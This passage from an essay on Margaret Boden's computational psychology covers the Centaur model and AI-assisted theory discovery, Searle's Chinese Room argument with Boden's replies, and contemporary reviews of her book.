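*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that even if Centaur passed every such test, matching outputs could not distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. The two ways of getting 85 from 47 + 38 present the same difficulty. Boden wanted a theory to specify the succession of mental states, but Centaur's score measures only how well it predicts the answers. Evidence from inside the model doesn't settle the matter yet either. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal states predict brain activity better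 than Llama's do, but this correlation doesn't identify the steps of a mental procedure.

Binz and colleagues themselves describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step, and they give an example of how it might help. People chose between two products rated by four experts. Using another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted but this strategy missed, and found that people sometimes followed a more reliable expert even when the other product had more good ratings. A weighted mixture of the two strategies fitted the data about as well as Centaur and, unlike Centaur, was a theory that a psychologist could read.

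Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues took this much further in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026). They had AI agents invent theories of such choices, design experiments to distinguish them and revise the losing theory, for 25 rounds, with Centaur in place of human participants. They then tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people. The better one predicted the proportion choosing each product with a root-mean-square error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 33 for Take-the-Best, a classic theory in which people choose using the most reliable rating that differs between the products. Theories the same system developed using those ten human experiments did only slightly better, at about 13 points.

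In the winning theory, people check the ratings in order of reliability and may stop when they find a relatively large difference. If they don't stop, they add up all the ratings, giving the reliable ones more weight. This is an effective procedure of the kind Boden wanted, and a neural network helped to find it. It is also the best reply so far to the charge that Centaur is useless for explanation, though the explanation is in the procedure, not in Centaur.

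The result covers one kind of decision, similar to those in experiments in Centaur's training data. Jagadish and colleagues warn that in other cases the agents could produce a theory of Centaur rather than of people. They recommend switching to human participants when the competing theories start to make similar predictions, or when the experiments move too far from the training data.

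## Whether psychology can be computational: Searle's objection, Boden's reply and the reviews

If Searle was right, a program might match people's errors and timing perfectly and still explain nothing about their minds. Boden answers him in chapter 8 of *Computer Models of Mind* (pages 238 to 251). The bibliography of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists these pages as the source of her essay "Escaping from the Chinese Room". The essay also appears directly after Searle's paper in *The Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, an anthology edited by Boden (1990).

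### The Chinese Room

Searle was attacking Roger Schank's claim that the programs his group had written at Yale understood stories. These programs answered questions about simple stories, such as one about a visit to a restaurant.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule-book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in slips of Chinese symbols, and he uses the rule-book to choose which symbols to pass back. He doesn't know that the slips are questions and that he is giving good answers. If the people outside also asked him questions in English, his answers would be just as good, but he would understand only the English ones.

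The argument against what Searle calls "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer really understands, goes like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

In 1984 he gave a more general version:

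1. Programs are purely formal, which means that they deal with the shapes of symbols and not with their meanings.
2. Minds have contents. A belief, for example, is about the weather.
3. Formal operations on symbols are not enough to produce contents.
4. Therefore programs by themselves are not enough to produce minds.

The room is his evidence for the third premise. Philosophers call the property in the second premise intentionality.

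Boden considers Searle's claims that purely formal theories cannot explain mental processes and that computer hardware, unlike the brain's "neuroprotein", obviously lacks the causal powers to produce them.

Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't by itself show that computational theories can't explain the mind. A weather program can help explain storms without producing any rain. Boden could therefore have granted that no computer understands anything and still defended computational psychology, but she went further and argued that running a program involves a little understanding.

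### What is special about neuroprotein?

Searle held that certain causal features of the brain produce intentionality. According to *Robot Intentionality II*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, he accepted that other materials might also produce it if they shared the relevant causal powers.

Boden replies that nobody knows how brain matter produces intentionality, so our intuitions about silicon prove very little. According to the course summary *boden bullet points*, she compares the brain with things that science has explained, such as photosynthesis. Its mechanism seems obvious now, but it would not have seemed a reasonable guess before chemistry had advanced far enough.

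She also writes that, for psychologists, "it is not the biochemistry as such which matters" but the information it carries (p. 241). A cell in the retina interests a theorist of vision because it responds to edges, and a cell made of something else that responded to the same edges would play the same part in the theory. The Texas A&M notes make a similar point with billiards, which would hardly work as a game if the balls were replaced with cubes of the same material.

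The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing your brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to every input as the old cells did. You would go on talking as before, but on Searle's view you would eventually stop meaning anything by what you said. This conclusion is hard to believe, though Searle's supporters could accept it.

I find this part of Boden's reply convincing as far as it goes.

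It shows only that silicon is not obviously unsuitable. It does not address Searle's main argument, which was about programs, not what computers are made of.

### Who understands in the robot?

Some critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot, so that cameras and motors would connect its symbols with real things. Lee (2002) quotes Searle's answer in *The Robot Reply*. Searle again takes the computer's place, but now some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from a television camera, and some of those he gives out move the robot's arms and legs. He doesn't know any of this. Searle concludes that the robot "has no intentional states at all".

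In Boden's version the robot throws bean sprouts into a wok. Searle plays the part of the robot's brain, and Boden thinks he is wrong to look for understanding there, because computational psychologists do not say that brains see bean sprouts or understand English. She writes that "intentional states such as these are properties of people, not of brains" (p. 244). The brain makes it possible for the person to understand.

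Some critics said that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule-book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system but still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" meant.

The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block replied that this would be more like having two people in one head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with the robot. If you ask it in Chinese what it sees, it may mention an old friend, but if you telephone Searle inside and ask him in English, he may complain about the endless instruction books. This supports Boden's distinction, since Searle's ignorance need not be the robot's, though whether the robot understands anything is still an open question.

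### The English reply

Boden's English reply is more ambitious. In a passage reprinted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Problem Set 04*, she argues that running a program always involves some understanding, "at least of the rule-book", since Searle can do his job only because he knows the language of the rules.

Suppose one rule is "If the slip has two triangular shapes, find the matching card and pass it through the window." Searle has to understand "if", "two", "triangular", "find" and "window". Other rules would probably require him to understand "not" and "before". If the rules parse the Chinese sentences, he also needs words such as "noun". But he doesn't need "restaurant" or "chlorophyll", and Boden says he could forget 99 per cent of his English vocabulary and it would make no difference.

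The English he still needs is equivalent to the programming language of a computer that gives the same answers. Boden therefore thinks the computer must have some understanding too. She supports this with a view of language on which words and sentences are "mini-programs" that set off mental activity. On this view, learning a language means setting up causal connections between words and the world, and between words and the procedures for interpreting them. A computer's instructions resemble words in that they also set off procedures.

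The weak point is the step from the man to the machine. A bicycle lock with the code 471 opens only if its dials show 4, 7 and 1. A guard ordered to open a door on the same condition would have to understand "if" and "and", but the lock needs only notches in the right places. Similarly, a processor might carry out mechanically the instructions that Searle has to read.

Boden could answer that, unlike a lock, which does one thing, a processor can carry out instructions in any new order a programmer thinks of. The philosopher John Haugeland would have agreed with her, since he argued that we can make sense of a computer as executing a program only if we see its processor as "responding to the program prescriptions as meaningful". But the processor is still a mechanism, however flexible it is, and we may describe it this way only because it is convenient.

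Boden's answer to the robot case makes the English reply harder to defend. In that answer, she warned against attributing a person's understanding to the brain and pointed out that the man in the room is conscious while a computer's processor is not. She can avoid a contradiction by saying that the processor has a much more limited kind of understanding than a person. But then Searle's ordinary grasp of English is poor evidence that the processor has this limited kind.

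Even if the reply succeeds, it shows only that the computer would understand something like "find" and "compare". The computer would still understand no Chinese and nothing about restaurants, so the reply would not vindicate Schank. But even this slight understanding would refute Searle, who claimed that running a program is never enough for intentionality and that a computer's understanding is not partial but "zero".

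Boden's reply works better as a criticism of the thought experiment. Searle wanted an example of symbol manipulation without understanding, but the man in the room understands his instructions, so it is not a pure example.

### What a running program does

Boden's last reply disputes the premise that programs are purely formal. A program printed on paper is a list of symbols, but running it makes things happen in a machine. She writes that these consequences give the program "a toehold in semantics" (p. 250). The meaning she has in mind depends on what a symbol causes, not on what it names. For example, an instruction that turns a point on the screen red is connected to the point's turning red.

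The philosopher David Chalmers later parodied the premise. In his version, recipes are purely formal, nothing purely formal is enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The mistake is to ignore what happens when someone carries out the recipe.

But Boden's toehold is too small to explain how a symbol could stand for a hamburger. An instruction simply causes whatever it causes, so it can't be wrong in the way that the paralysed patient's belief about where an arm ends can be. If a fault makes the "red" instruction turn the point green, we call this an error only because we know what the programmer wanted.

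A robot would help, since its cameras and arms could connect its symbols with real hamburgers. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that a state also needs the right history to have content, and that most machines lack such a history. On his account, a machine might acquire one by learning. This would take Boden well beyond the claim that any running program has some meaning.

### Does the brain need an interpreter?

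Searle assumed in his 1980 Chinese Room argument that computers manipulate symbols, but he later decided that this conceded too much. In his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argued that nothing in physics makes a voltage a 0 or a 1, so someone has to treat it as one. On the textbook definition of computation, he said, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules matched the structure of the program.

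This isn't a problem for a desktop computer, because its user interprets what it does, but a brain has no user. Marr described vision as producing a three-dimensional description of the scene, and Searle asked, "Who is reading the description?" If a little man in the head reads it, we still have to explain how he sees.

The usual solution is to divide the work among simpler and simpler parts. A machine may multiply six by eight by repeated addition, and add by changing 0s to 1s and 1s to 0s. The simplest parts need no intelligence. Searle objected that someone still has to count the physical states of those parts as 0s and 1s. We could describe a nail as computing how far to go into a board, but nobody thinks this explains hammering.

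Boden's position allows an answer to Searle's example of the wall. A calculator that gives 85 for 47 + 38 would have given 86 for 47 + 39. Someone might find a pattern in the wall that matches the first sum, but the pattern would not have changed correctly if the numbers had been different. Chalmers and Block raised this objection. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but he thought symbols would still depend on an observer.

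The description in Marr's theory needs no inner reader if other processes use it. For example, a representation of a cup's position can guide your hand to the cup. This fits Boden's causal view of meaning, but it brings back Mellor's question of why such a state counts as a representation, since one state of a nail also causes the next without representing anything.

Searle's own example of good brain science also supports Boden's case. He quotes a famous study of the frog's eye to show that biologists can explain vision without a computational level. But the passage he quotes is about "contrast detectors", fibres that respond when a sharp edge moves into view and stops, but not when the general lighting changes. The passage includes some anatomy, but most of it describes the information the fibres carry, which is what Boden thought psychologists should study.

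### Must a scientific psychology be computational?

On page 262, Boden makes her strongest claim, that any possible science of psychology must be expressible in computational terms. Searle agrees if she means only that a computer can simulate the brain, which he says follows "trivially" from Church's thesis. He takes the thesis to mean that a computer can simulate anything we can describe precisely enough as a set of steps. But he says the same of the weather and the New York stock market, so on this reading meteorology is as computational as psychology.

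Even this reading is not quite trivial, because the brain might have basic operations that no standard computer can carry out, as the philosophers Jack Copeland and Mark Sprevak point out. But Boden clearly means more than simulation. She thinks mental processes are themselves computations, which is a substantive claim, since Searle denies it.

Jerry Fodor, an early champion of computational psychology, came to doubt that it could account for how we find the best explanation of what we observe. If you come home to an open front door, you may suspect a burglar, the wind or your sister, and almost anything you know could affect which you choose. Fodor thought that mental computations respond only to local features of representations, so they could not be sensitive to everything relevant.

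Boden uses "computational" so broadly that if someone discovered a new kind of mechanism that solved Fodor's problem, she could probably call it computational. Her claim about representations is therefore more open to refutation, because a successful psychology that did without them would be a counterexample.

Boden's claim also begins with a condition, "if a psychological science is possible at all". Suppose a chemist explains, without mentioning representations, why alcohol slows people's reactions. Boden could reasonably say that this is physiology and not psychology. But if she said so about every explanation that leaves out representations, her claim would become true by definition.

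Boden is much more cautious about particular theories. By page 264 she expects the current approaches to prove insufficient, yet she recommends "confidence, rather than mere hope" about future work. These attitudes are compatible, but together they make it hard to say what kind of failure would change her mind.

### What the reviewers thought

Tore Nordenstam praised the book's clarity, but in *Book Reviews* he called the field's achievements "not that impressive to those who are not part of the game". He found its questions "much bigger than the answers" and thought this could justify cautious pessimism as easily as Boden's cautious optimism.

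His main example was the remark about Ruskin's birthday card. To understand it, he argued, you have to know birthday customs and their place in our lives, which is very different from analysing grammar and word meanings. A computational psychologist could reply that Schank's programs already used "scripts" listing what usually happens in restaurants, and that someone could write one for birthdays. But if Ruskin is the Victorian art critic, who died in 1900, the speaker is probably joking, which a script for buying cards would not normally cover.

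Programs no longer depend on such scripts. The Stanford entry describes ChatGPT readily explaining what a hamburger is, which was Searle's example of something a program could not understand. Nordenstam's doubts about what programs can do with cultural knowledge therefore look dated. His doubts about psychology are harder to dismiss, since a language model can explain a custom without showing how people understand it. He ended by asking how far we are information processors and what else we are.

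The book also had readers outside AI and philosophy. West (1989), a psychologist at Royal Holloway and Bedford New College, reviewed it for a journal of the Royal College of Psychiatrists under the title *Computer Models of the Mind*. Andrew Olson of Johns Hopkins University reviewed it in 1991, citing Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures*, Marr's *Vision*, and Steven Pinker and Jacques Mehler's *Connections and Symbols*.

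Hilary Putnam, one of the principal architects of the computational theory of mind, had raised a different complaint about *Minds and Mechanisms* in February 1982. He thought that Boden alternated between a "disclaimer mode" and a "selling mode". In the first, she denied that computers could really have intentional states and warned against intellectual "imperialism" in AI. In the second, she described machines as having a point of view and suggested that they could counteract the dehumanising effects of a mechanistic view of the world.

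*Computer Models of Mind* also combines a very strong claim with a disclaimer, but these two are easier to reconcile. Psychology might have to be computational even if every current theory is wrong, whereas it is much harder to see how a machine could have a point of view if none of its states are really about anything. By 1988 Boden had moved to an intermediate position, holding that a running program has a minimal kind of meaning but does not yet understand a story.
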